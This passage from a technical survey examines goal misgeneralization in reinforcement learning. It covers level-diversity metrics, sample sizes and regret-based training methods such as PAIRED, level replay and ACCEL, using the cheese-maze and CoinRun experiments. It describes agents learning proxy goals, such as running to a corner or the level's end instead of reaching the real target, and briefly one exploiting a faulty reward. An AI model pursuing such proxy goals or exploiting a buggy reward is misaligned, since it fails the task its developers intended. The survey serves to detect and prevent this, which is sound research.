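The networks helped a great deal with empty space in Boxoban, but the results varied widely between runs. The large network's figure of 0.565 had a standard deviation of 0.303 across the five runs, because in some runs the network failed to learn the task at all. No method captured corridors, even though the networks were trained to predict them.

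For finding proxy goals, the more serious limitation is that researchers chose the metrics the networks learned to predict. A network can predict empty space and linearity without tracking where the goal is. In the Mario experiments it couldn't have tracked the goal, because Withington and Tokarchuk first reduced the levels' 28 tile types to five, which turned the end-of-level marker into empty space. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the closest thing in those levels to CoinRun's coin.

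Compressing the layouts directly doesn't require choosing metrics, but it gives little weight to small objects. In mazes like those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, so two random layouts differ in about 63 of their 169 squares, while moving the cheese changes only two. The distance between two levels would therefore depend almost entirely on their walls, even though the position of the cheese determines what the mouse should do.

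General-purpose image models may not help either. *The Five-Dollar Model* (2023) evaluated generated game graphics with CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images. CLIP easily distinguished real emoji and character images from random ones, but it did not score real game maps meaningfully higher than random arrangements of tiles. The team suspects that CLIP detects order even in a random map because each tile is already a picture of something, such as a tree or a door.

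Embeddings could still be useful to a developer who has examples from deployment. One of the Mario plots clearly separated one generator's levels from the others, without anyone having to name the difference beforehand. If deployment levels were separated from generated ones in the same way, the developer could open a few of each and look for the reason. The method would work less well for a gap like CoinRun's, where the only difference might be the position of one small object.

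### The test that nobody has published

No published study appears to have used the plot from an expressive range analysis of a training generator to predict whether agents would misgeneralize, and then checked which goal they learned.

The nearest precedent is *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), in which Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues wrote level generators for four simple games, trained agents on the generated levels, and tested them on levels designed by people. They also used dimensionality reduction and clustering to map the generated levels and see how closely these resembled the human designs. In a version of Frogger, the best agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. In Solarfox, agents did about equally well on both. They conclude that success on human-designed levels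 depends heavily on how the generator works.

The main measure was the score, which doesn't show what a failing agent was trying to do. In a game based on The Legend of Zelda, the agent has to take a key and leave through a door. One agent became good at fighting and avoiding enemies but only sometimes took the key and left. The researchers couldn't tell whether it was getting lost in the maze, which would be a capability failure, or not aiming for the key and door at all, which would look much more like goal misgeneralization.

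*Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) compares four generators of maps for training a wheeled robot to navigate, and describes this as the first systematic comparison of generator types. An agent trained only on open spaces with scattered obstacles reached its destination on 99.5% of new maps of that kind but on only 3.3% of mazes, crashing on the rest. Agents trained on all four kinds of map succeeded 91.5% of the time on average. These results show how much the choice of generator can affect an agent's ability to reach a destination, but there was little doubt about what the destination was, because the robot received its direction and distance as input.

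Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked which goal their agents learned and found that the share of levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy made a large difference. This supports counting such levels. But they built a separate generator for each class of level and mixed the two in known proportions, so they didn't have to discover the gap from a sample.

A direct test would start with generators whose gaps nobody had introduced on purpose. The analysts would have to choose their metrics and candidate proxies, and record their predictions, before anyone trained an agent. Each generator would need several agents, since the colour experiments show that the random numbers used in training can change what an agent prefers. The test levels would need to separate the true goal from each proxy, so that the analysts didn't mistake an agent that couldn't find its way for one pursuing the wrong goal.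 A second group of analysts could use only linearity and leniency, to test whether the more carefully chosen metrics predicted anything that these standard ones missed. Small mazes would be an easy place to start, because exact solvers for them already exist.

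## Coverage as a number, and whether it predicts generalization

Inspecting plots by eye is impractical for a developer who changes a generator every week or has fifty of them to compare. An automatic check can use a single number instead. Several coverage measures are available, and they can give very different values for the same training levels.

### Share of cells filled

The simplest number comes straight from the plot:

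filled cells / all cells

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Diversity of Game Scenarios*, class coverage among "cumulative scores", which combine several metrics into one figure.

Coverage depends on the sample size as well as the generator. If a generator fills 100 cells with equal probability, a sample of 100 levels will fill about 63 of them, while 1,000 levels will fill nearly all. Two generators can be compared only on the same grid and with the same number of samples. A cell also counts as filled after one level, so coverage doesn't measure how common that kind of level is.

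### Conditions and pairs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicEnvGen*, use a number that doesn't need a plot. They generate simulated homes for testing household robots, and list the variables that affect how a robot should do its task. A *condition* is one variable with one value, such as "the window is open". Their measure of a set of environments is

conditions that appear in at least one environment / all possible conditions

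Suppose a platform game has three features: the coin is on the left or right, the agent starts on the left or right, and a monster is present or absent. That makes six conditions, and two levels can cover them all. One level has the coin and the agent on the left and no monster, and the other has both on the right and a monster. Condition coverage is then 100%, even though the agent always starts on the coin's side. The imaginary maze generator that put the cheese on the dish would also reach 100%, because each object appeared in all ten positions.

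*Pairwise coverage* detects this. It comes from software testing, where some faults appear only when two settings occur together. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the general form as the proportion of valid combinations of *t* values that appear in a data set. Pairwise coverage is the case where *t* is 2. The three features make 12 pairs of values, and the two levels above contain only 6 of them. For the cheese and dish, 10 of the 100 pairs appear.

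A set of levels with 100% pairwise coverage is a *covering array of strength 2*. Ten on/off features have 1,024 combinations, but six levels can include every pair of values. In one such set, all ten features are off in the first level, and each feature is on in a different three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three levels from five, so there is one for each feature. Any two of these choices share at least one level, where both features are on. Each choice also includes a level that the other lacks, where only one of the two features is on.

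Pairs can still miss a pattern involving three features, such as the earlier example of a monster that appears exactly when the agent and the coin are on opposite sides. Four levels are enough to show it:

| Level | Coin | Agent's start | Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | No |
| 2 | Left | Right | Yes |
| 3 | Right | Left | Yes |
| 4 | Right | Right | No |

All 12 pairs appear, but only 4 of the 8 three-way combinations do.

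Software engineers often find that testing low-order combinations is enough. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) cites a review of fifteen years of medical device recalls, in which testing every pair could have detected 97% of the defects and testing every triple 99%. This doesn't carry over to training. A software fault shows up the first time its combination occurs, but a combination that occurs in only one level in a million has almost no effect on what an agent learns.

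The evidence for condition coverage also comes from testing. Wang and colleagues took 50 household tasks, wrote out the decisions in each as a tree, and measured how many paths through the trees the generated homes covered. They ran 150 deliberately faulty robot policies in those homes. Their method, using the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, covered 99% of the paths and exposed 93% of the faulty policies. An earlier generator, Holodeck, covered 37% and exposed 25%. Across the five methods they compared, higher coverage went with more faults found. But they had planted the faults in the robots' decision logic, where covering every decision path is most likely to help.

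Their list of conditions also starts from what the task requires, so it can miss the irrelevant features that a proxy often depends on. For example, nobody analysing how to find the cheapest Airbnb listing would include the order in which the site displays the listings.

If a developer has examples from deployment, a two-sample version is more useful. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) measures the share of combinations in one data set that are missing from another. If the first set contains deployment levels and the second contains training levels, a high share means the agent will meet many combinations it never saw in training. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) uses coverage measures to anticipate the errors of classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. However, it notes that other researchers have criticized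 earlier applications of coverage to deep learning.

### Energy distance

The two-sample version of pairwise coverage records only whether a combination is present. *Energy distance* also depends on how often each kind of level occurs. Let X and X′ be the metric values of two randomly drawn training levels, and Y and Y′ those of two randomly drawn deployment levels. The energy distance is

2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

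where E means the average over many draws. (Some software reports the square root.) It compares the typical difference between the two sets with the typical differences inside each of them, and it is zero only when the two distributions of metric values are identical.

Suppose a level is divided into ten sections, and the coin's position can be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In training the coin is always at 1, and in deployment it is equally likely to be at any of the ten positions. On average, a training coin and a deployment coin are 0.45 apart, two training coins are 0 apart, and two deployment coins are 0.33 apart. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.45 − 0 − 0.33 = 0.57.

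With several metrics, |X − Y| becomes the distance between two points, and someone has to decide how to weight each metric. If twenty metrics describe the walls and one describes the coin, a large difference in the coin's position may barely change the distance.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score needs no deployment levels and no grid. It is an estimate of the effective number of different items in a sample, an idea that *The Vendi Score* (2022) takes from the way ecologists count species. The calculation has three steps:

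1. Compare every pair of the n levels with a similarity function that gives 1 for identical levels and 0 for levels with nothing in common. The results form a table K with n rows and n columns.
2. Divide K by n and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. If the levels fall into groups of identical copies with nothing in common between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are simply each group's share of the sample.
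3. Compute exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), the exponential of their entropy.

Four identical levels score 1, and four with nothing in common score 4. Two levels with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a score of about 1.75.

Rare levels hardly affect the Vendi Score. If 99 levels are identical and one is completely different, the score is 1.06. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores that give rare items more or less weight. In this example, the version most sensitive to rare items, which counts the nonzero eigenvalues, would give 2, while the least sensitive, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, would give 1.01. Someone looking for rare distinguishing levels would want a version that gives rare items more weight.

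The similarity function matters even more. A thousand mazes with the cheese always in the corner could score close to 1,000 if the function compares walls, but would score exactly 1 if it compares only the position of the cheese. The scores that developers quote for environments written by language models, as in *SPADE* (2026), also depend on this choice.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 such measures, including the Vendi score. It distinguishes three properties of a data set: the number of categories, how evenly items are spread among them, and how different the categories are. The team built series of data sets in which only one of these properties changed, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. No measure responded to one property alone, so a higher score doesn't show which kind of diversity has increased. On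 sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score's average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. When the team computed similarities with a model of writing style, the measures could no longer capture differences in topic.

### Three generators compared

Suppose three generators make CoinRun-like levels, each divided into ten sections. The first generator always puts the coin at the end. The second does too, except in one level out of 5,000, where it puts the coin in a random section. The third makes the same exception in one level out of 50. The Vendi score here treats two levels as identical if their coins are in the same section and as completely different otherwise. For a million levels from each generator, the statistics are roughly as follows.

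| Statistic | Never random | Random in 1 of 5,000 | Random in 1 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections with at least one coin | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Energy distance from evenly spread coins | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.547 |
| Vendi score (maximum 10) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Levels with the coin away from the end | 0% | 0.018% | 1.8% |

Koch and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make agents run past it much less often. A developer using the energy distance or the Vendi score would conclude that such a generator was almost as bad as one that never moves the coin. The share of sections filled has the opposite fault, since a generator that moves the coin a hundred times less often would still get a perfect score.

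The last row separates all three because it is close to α, the share of distinguishing levels. It is also the only row that requires someone to have thought of "run to the end" as a possible proxy.

### How many levels to sample

A developer estimates α by counting distinguishing levels in a sample, and rare ones may not appear at all. With n independent draws, the chance of seeing at least one is

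1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If α is 0.0001, a sample of 10,000 levels contains one on average, but the chance of at least one is only about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 levels.

The 0.03% limit given earlier for a kind of level that never appears in 10,000 draws comes from the same formula. Setting (1 − α)^10,000 equal to 0.05 gives an α of about 0.0003. If α were any higher, at least 95% of samples of that size would contain a distinguishing level. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of levels sampled.

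The difference between zero and 0.0003 may not matter much for goal misgeneralization. In the small grid worlds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, ordinary training needed somewhere between 1% and 10% of levels to be distinguishing, so either value would be a bad sign. Precision matters more near a cut-off. If 10 levels out of 1,000 are distinguishing, the 95% range for α is about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 out of 10,000, it narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

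Training on a fixed set of levels adds another source of chance. If α is 0.001 and the set has 1,000 levels, there is a 37% chance that it contains no distinguishing level, so two developers with the same generator could end up with quite different risks. They should therefore count the distinguishing levels in the training set itself. The formula also assumes independent draws. If a language model writes levels in batches and repeats itself within each batch, 10,000 levels may be equivalent to far fewer independent draws.

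### Experiments that counted levels

Variety in training clearly affects how well agents do in new levels. The best-known experiments measured variety in the crudest possible way, by counting levels. OpenAI's CoinRun results, averaged over five repetitions, show the percentage of levels that agents solved:

| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
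|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The difference in performance between training and new levels, or *generalization gap*, shrinks steadily as the number of levels grows. With 4,000 levels it is about 12 points for the simple network and 2 for the deeper one, so the number of levels an agent needs depends on its network as well as the generator. It also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, a deep network with memory still had a gap of 24 points after training on 1,000 levels, and the gap didn't close until roughly 100,000.

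Every level in the CoinRun table, including the new ones, had its coin at the far right. Going from 100 levels to an unlimited supply added no new coin positions, so 98.3% success on new levels doesn't show whether the agent learned to get the coin or to run right. OpenAI also built a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered around each level. Running right would not have been enough there, but the team again measured only the score.

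McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, repeated the experiment in four multiplayer games, including a cooking game and a version of capture the flag. They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on 100 new ones. They measured performance by skill ratings from match results in capture the flag and by reward in the other three games. The gap between training and test performance approached zero at around 1,000 levels in all four games. They acknowledge that their levels may be "unique in ways which are irrelevant to the agents", which is the basic problem with measuring coverage by counting levels.

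In multi-agent games, the other players are also part of the situation an agent faces. McKee and colleagues measured the variety of these players using *expected action variation*, the probability that two agents drawn at random from a group would act differently in the same state. Training larger groups together raised this probability in every game, but agents from the more varied groups did better in only two of the four games.

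### Comparing the range of levels

Justesen and colleagues came closer to measuring the range of generated levels. For each of their four games, they generated 1,000 levels at the highest difficulty and added the five human-designed levels. They converted each level into a list of ones and zeros recording the tile at each position, reduced the lists to two dimensions with principal component analysis, and used a clustering algorithm to find groups of nearby points.

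The table compares those maps with the scores of the agents that did best on the hardest generated levels. Scores are percentages of the maximum possible, and the last column gives the range over the five human-made levels.

| Game | Clusters | Where the human-made levels fell | Score on generated levels | Score on human-made levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 3 | Inside two of the clusters | 63% | 45–76% |
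| Zelda | 1 | Inside the cluster | 66% | 11–47% |
| Boulderdash | 1 | Far outside it | 28% | 10–20% |
| Frogs | 19 | Four near one small cluster, one far away | 57% | 0% |

The results for Solarfox and Boulderdash fit the idea that agents do well on levels that resemble their training levels, although the Solarfox scores come from a single trained agent. The Zelda results don't fit, because the agents did much worse on the human-made levels even though those levels looked typical on the map. In Frogs, the outlying level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces, but this can't explain why the agents also failed on the other four levels. Justesen and colleagues say they don't know exactly why.

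These are again scores, and in Frogs they may not distinguish agents that learned to reach the goal from agents that learned to move up. The goal is always at the top of the screen, and the trained agents always moved towards it. Justesen and colleagues suspect that this made navigation easier to learn than in the other games. The goal's position is fixed in the same way as the coin's in CoinRun, and they didn't test the agents with the goal anywhere else.

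### Surface measures and abilities

More recent experiments with larger collections of tasks suggest that more variety is not always better. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) studied agents that keep learning as their tasks change. A small amount of diversity in the first tasks helped the agents learn later ones, but a large amount hindered them.

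The variety that matters may be in the worked solutions a model learns from before reinforcement learning, not in the environments. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares language models that first learned from varied solutions with models that first learned from similar ones, with the same recipe for reinforcement learning afterwards. One model with 7 billion parameters had eight attempts at each problem in environments that the first stage had left out. It solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems after learning from varied solutions than after learning from similar ones, a difference that no measurement of the environments could have predicted.

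The clearest evidence against surface measures comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*. They collected 200 visual games and puzzles, each able to generate many instances, and set 30 aside for testing. They then chose 30 of the others for training in different ways, using the same model and the same amount of training each time. The gains are relative to the untrained model's results on the 30 test environments:

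| How they chose the training environments | Average gain |
|---|---|
| At random, balanced across human-made categories | 2.2% |
| As different as possible in their written descriptions | 2.8% |
| As different as possible in their code | 19.5% |
| By the abilities they require, avoiding overlap and conflict | 40.3% |

Choosing environments with varied descriptions was hardly better than choosing at random. For the last row, Zhu and colleagues had two existing models attempt every environment 20 times each. A third model split the attempts into steps such as "identifying the target position", which gave each environment a profile of the abilities it requires.

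But covering more abilities was not enough by itself. The method also avoided environments that pulled the model's training in opposite directions, and without that rule the gain fell from 40.3% to 2.8%. Adding more environments could also lower performance. When each environment contributed the same number of training examples, success on the test environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160.

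Zhu and colleagues wanted to make a model more capable, and a profile of abilities suits that aim. But it has the same weakness as linearity and leniency when used to anticipate a wrong goal. Reaching a coin at the end of a level takes much the same running, jumping and dodging as reaching one halfway along, so the profile could look almost the same whether or not the coin's position varied between levels.

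## Training methods that search for situations the agent gets wrong

Every measurement so far depends on someone choosing what to measure. *Unsupervised environment design* uses the agent's mistakes instead. During training, an algorithm keeps choosing or making levels based on the agent's performance, and the best-known versions favour levels where the agent performs furthest below the best possible result. A mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner does badly whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so the algorithm gives it more of those mazes, even if nobody suspected the problem beforehand. However, the search needs an agent to test, so it can find gaps only once training has begun.

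### Regret and the worst case

In symbols, the regret of policy π in level θ, its shortfall from the best possible return there, is

G(π; θ) = max V_true(·; θ) − V_true(π; θ)

For a mouse that always runs to the corner, three mazes might compare as follows:

| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
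| Cheese behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm that looked only for low returns would rate the last two mazes equally, although no mouse can learn anything from the last one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an algorithm on the cheese-in-the-corner game. In most runs, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the levels from the generator that puts the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

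*Minimax regret* is a rule from decision theory that Leonard Savage published in 1951. It selects the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

min over π of (max over Λ of G(π; Λ))

where G(π; Λ) is the average regret over levels drawn from Λ. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. The corner-running mouse loses 0.95 in those levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is about 0.01. A clumsier mouse that always goes for the cheese, but wanders a little, loses 0.03 in every level. Training on the average favours the mouse with the wrong goal. Minimax regret favours the clumsy one, because its worst loss is 0.03 and the other's is 0.95.

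Researchers treat this as a game between the agent, which is trained to reduce regret, and a *level-chooser*, the part of the algorithm that selects levels to increase it. At a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the agent has a minimax-regret policy, but real training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

### Three level-choosers

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return in each level, which is usually unknown. The main methods differ in how they estimate regret and how they produce levels.

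*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which trains three networks together. A generator builds a level. Two agents then attempt it: the *protagonist*, which is the one the developers want to use, and the *antagonist*. The estimated regret is

antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The generator and the antagonist learn to widen this difference, while the protagonist learns to raise its own return. If a level is impossible, both agents fail and the difference is zero, so the generator gains nothing by building it. As the protagonist masters simple levels, the generator has to build harder ones to maintain the difference.

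PAIRED can in principle build levels that a random generator would almost never produce, but its generator is hard to train. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that the generator makes a long series of choices and gets a single score at the end, and that generators of this kind tend to produce too little variety. The regret estimate could also miss goal misgeneralization, because the antagonist learns from the same levels as the protagonist and both could adopt the same proxy goal. If both run to the corner and miss the cheese, the estimated regret is zero.

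*Robust prioritized level replay*, from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), doesn't learn to build levels. It draws them from an ordinary random generator and keeps the useful ones. The version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used stores 4,096 levels and switches between two kinds of round:

1. In an exploring round, it draws a batch of new levels, runs the agent in them without training it, and estimates the regret. Levels with high enough regret replace others in the store.
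2. In a replay round, it picks levels from the store, favouring those with high regret and those it hasn't used for a while. It trains the agent on them and updates the estimates.

The method runs about two exploring rounds for each replay round. It is called "robust" because the agent trains only on levels chosen for high regret. An earlier version also trained the agent on random levels, which weakened the link to minimax regret.

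Level replay can't design levels, but it needs to find a rare one only once. In a run of 200 million training steps with batches of 256 levels, it draws about 3 million new levels. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, it encounters about 30 of them. Ordinary training would encounter about 16 in the same number of steps and use each in a single batch, while level replay can return to one for as long as the agent keeps failing on it. Level replay can also draw its levels from PAIRED's generator, and *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains that this combination keeps PAIRED's theoretical guarantee.

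ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds a third kind of round after each replay. It makes small random edits to the levels it has just replayed, tests the agent on the edited versions, and stores those with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made twelve edits to each level, such as removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. If so, editing one maze that exposes a mistake can produce many mazes that expose the same mistake.

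Level replay and ACCEL have no second agent, so they need another way to estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimates. The *max-latest* estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there, and it can be used in almost any game. The *oracle-latest* estimate replaces the agent's highest return with the best possible return, which a program calculates exactly by solving the level. This is feasible in few settings other than small grid worlds. The current average still comes from a sample of attempts, but the estimate is close to the true regret.

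### Why a small worst-case regret rules out a proxy

Under Theorem 1, training on the average can accept a policy that follows the proxy if the share of distinguishing levels, α, is no larger than the tolerance ε. Theorem 2 replaces the average with the worst case. Suppose training finds a policy π whose worst regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. Then, for any deployment distribution,

V_true(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V_true(·; Λ_deploy) − ε

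The proof takes three steps:

1. The agent can tell which level it is in, so some policy behaves optimally in every level. That policy has zero regret everywhere, which makes zero the smallest achievable worst regret.
2. The worst regret of π is therefore at most ε.
3. The deployment distribution is one of the distributions the level-chooser could have picked, so the regret of π in deployment is at most ε too.

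In the earlier example for Theorem 1, a mouse that followed the proxy scored 0.99 in training, well within the tolerance of 0.05. Its regret in a distinguishing level was 1, twenty times the tolerance. An ideal level-chooser would give it only distinguishing levels until its behaviour changed.

The proof doesn't use α or the proxy goal, so the result covers the corner, the dish and proxy goals nobody has thought of. It also rules out the policy described earlier that fetches the cheese in every training level and runs to the corner in all the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show the converse, that any policy that stays within ε of the best under every possible deployment distribution must meet the minimax-regret condition. If the level-chooser only finds levels whose regret is within δ of the highest, the possible shortfall grows to ε + δ.

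The guarantee covers only levels that the level-chooser can select, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them. The second assumption may be harder to satisfy here than in ordinary training. Suppose a bug in a few mazes gives a large reward for touching a certain wall. A mouse that goes straight for the cheese has high regret in those mazes, according to the faulty reward, so the level-chooser would supply more of them. Under ordinary training, the same bug might be too rare to matter.

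### The experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the regret-based methods with *domain randomization*, which means training on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. For each of their three games they wrote one generator for distinguishing levels and another for levels where the proxy works, or nearly so:

| Game | Levels where the proxy works | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal |
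|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests |

They mixed the two generators with α from 0.00001 to 0.1, plus 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in keys and chests.

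The domain randomization thresholds given earlier were about 10% for cheese in the corner and for keys and chests, and about 1% for cheese on a dish. Agents trained below these thresholds had still learned to score well in levels where the proxy works. In distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

Agents trained with the regret-based methods kept the right goal at lower values of α, with one exception in keys and chests. In cheese in the corner, both level replay and ACCEL succeeded at an α of 1% with either estimate of regret, and some combinations succeeded at lower values. ACCEL with exact regret did best, succeeding in all three games at every positive α, including 0.00001. At that setting, ACCEL would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels in an entire training run on either cheese game, but it produced more by copying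 and editing them. Level replay with the max-latest estimate was generally the weakest of the four combinations.

All methods got the same number of training steps, but the regret-based ones also spent time testing levels, so a run in a cheese game took about 80 minutes instead of 40. Extra time alone doesn't explain their advantage, because in cheese on a dish, at the lowest values of α, even the 1.5-billion-step runs mentioned earlier did worse than most regret-based runs of 200 million steps.

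Two further tests varied what the agents saw. In the first, giving the agent more copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to produce dish-seekers, as described earlier, but hardly affected the regret-based methods. This is encouraging because developers seldom know which features a network will learn most easily. The second test varied the size of the square region around the corner where the distinguishing levels placed the cheese. Domain randomization did badly at every size, but the regret-based methods still found these levels, and in some cases their agents learned to fetch cheese from anywhere in the maze.

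In "cheese in the corner", the team tested one agent from each training set-up on 122 versions of the same maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with the better methods did well at more positions, but some successful agents still had blind spots, positions where they did badly. An average over random test levels can easily hide a few such positions.

### Measuring coverage while the agent trains

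Abdel Sadek and colleagues also plotted the share of the level-chooser's selections that were distinguishing levels, averaged over training. Under domain randomization, this share is α. Under a regret-based method, it is the coverage the agent gets, which can be far higher than the generator's.

Suppose α is 0.001 and 20% of the selected levels are distinguishing. The agent then practises on distinguishing levels 200 times as often as it would if levels came straight from the generator. For a mouse that loses everything in those levels, selection raises the average loss from 0.001, which is within a tolerance of 0.05, to 0.2, which exceeds it.

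In the experiments, the selected share was above α for every method in every game, except for methods using the max-latest estimate in keys and chests. The share fell as α fell, and below some value of α, which differed between methods, there were too few distinguishing levels to correct the agent. Theorem 2 has no such cut-off, so the cut-off measures how far the real algorithms are from the ideal one.

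A low share is harder to interpret than a high one. The level-chooser may never have found a distinguishing level, or it may have found some but underestimated the agent's regret in them. It may also have succeeded, because once the agent learns to fetch the cheese wherever it is, its regret in those levels disappears and the level-chooser stops choosing them. A developer could tell these cases apart by plotting the share over time and testing the agent separately on distinguishing levels. If the share rose and then fell, and the agent did well on the tests, that would suggest that the level-chooser had found distinguishing levels and the agent had learned from them.

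Counting distinguishing levels still requires a known proxy. A developer without one could run an expressive range analysis twice, once on the generator's output and once on the stored levels with high regret. In the cheese game, the distance from the cheese to the corner would be zero in nearly all the generator's levels and often large in the stored levels. A program could rank hundreds of metrics by how much they differ between the two sets, and a person could open a few dozen stored mazes and look for features that none of the metrics measure. Some of the differences would be unrelated to goals, since mazes with long or confusing routes also cause high regret.

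*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that combines a grid of features with a search for high regret, and uses it to look for weaknesses in TiZero, an agent already trained to play a football video game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball. It edits a stored situation, measures regret as how much better a reference policy does than TiZero in the new situation, and keeps that situation if the regret is larger than before. The result looks like an expressive range plot, but the colour of each cell shows regret instead of the number of levels. High regret in a cell shows that the agent has a problem there, while an empty or pale cell in an ordinary plot shows only that the generator rarely produces such levels. A person still had to choose the ball's position as the feature to plot.

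### Levels that the search can't reach

When α is zero, level replay has no distinguishing levels to store. ACCEL can still create them, but only if its edits are able to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four versions, which in cheese in the corner work as follows:

| Edits to each level | Effect on how well ACCEL worked |
|---|---|
| Twelve changes to the walls or the mouse's start, leaving the cheese alone | The main version, strong when α was above zero but with nothing to copy at zero |
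| Eleven such changes, then the cheese goes to a random square with probability α and otherwise to the corner | Weaker than the main version |
| Twelve changes, each with a one in twelve chance of placing the cheese in that same way | In between |
| Eleven changes to the walls or the start, then the cheese goes to a random square | Prevented goal misgeneralization even when α was zero |

The second version is weaker because its edits to a distinguishing level nearly always move the cheese back to the corner. The main version's edits leave the cheese where it is, so every edited copy of such a level also has its cheese away from the corner.

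The last version shows that search can produce a kind of level that the generator never does, but it worked because someone had written an edit that moves the cheese. If the CoinRun program had an editor that could change platforms, monsters and pits but not the coin's position, ACCEL could run for years without finding the problem. Developers don't need to choose a metric for these methods, but they have to decide which features of a level can vary. That choice is easier, because a programmer can go through everything the code places in a level and allow each item to move. This approach still misses features that the code doesn't represent.

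### Mistakes that the regret estimate misses

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomization. The estimate measures the agent against its own best attempt, so it detects a mistake only if the agent has avoided that mistake before.

Take a level with ten keys and three chests, where the best possible return is 2.9. An agent that fetches every key first gets about 2.5 each time. Its best attempt so far is 2.5, so the estimated regret is close to zero, although the true regret is 0.4. In a level with three keys and ten chests, the same agent might average 2.5 but once have been lucky and got 2.8. The estimate there is 0.3, and the level-chooser prefers the level that does nothing to discourage collecting keys. (These numbers are invented.)

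Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that high returns by luck are especially unlikely in levels with few chests. Editing levels then made things worse, because ACCEL filled its store with variations on the wrong levels. With exact regret, the same algorithm worked in the same game at every positive α, so the problem came from the regret estimate rather than the search.

In the cheese games, a mouse heading for the corner still makes some random moves and sometimes runs into cheese elsewhere. One such accident is enough for max-latest to detect the reward the mouse is missing. These accidents become rarer the more firmly an agent follows its proxy, so the estimate should work best early in training, before the agent has settled on a goal. It is also likely to be less reliable in long tasks, where agents don't reach the right result by accident.

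Abdel Sadek and colleagues are more hopeful about capable systems. They argue that better AI will also improve the systems that choose training levels, so that these can find or build the rare levels that expose a wrong goal. They may well be right about finding levels, but whether regret estimates also improve depends on having something that can achieve the best return when the agent doesn't, such as a solver or a second agent with a different goal.

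### When regret can't be reduced

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested level replay and ACCEL, but not PAIRED, on goal misgeneralization. Other groups have found faults in regret-based training or proposed replacements for parts of it. They measured how well agents solved their tasks, but not which goal the agents pursued when they failed, so the consequences for goal misgeneralization have to be inferred.

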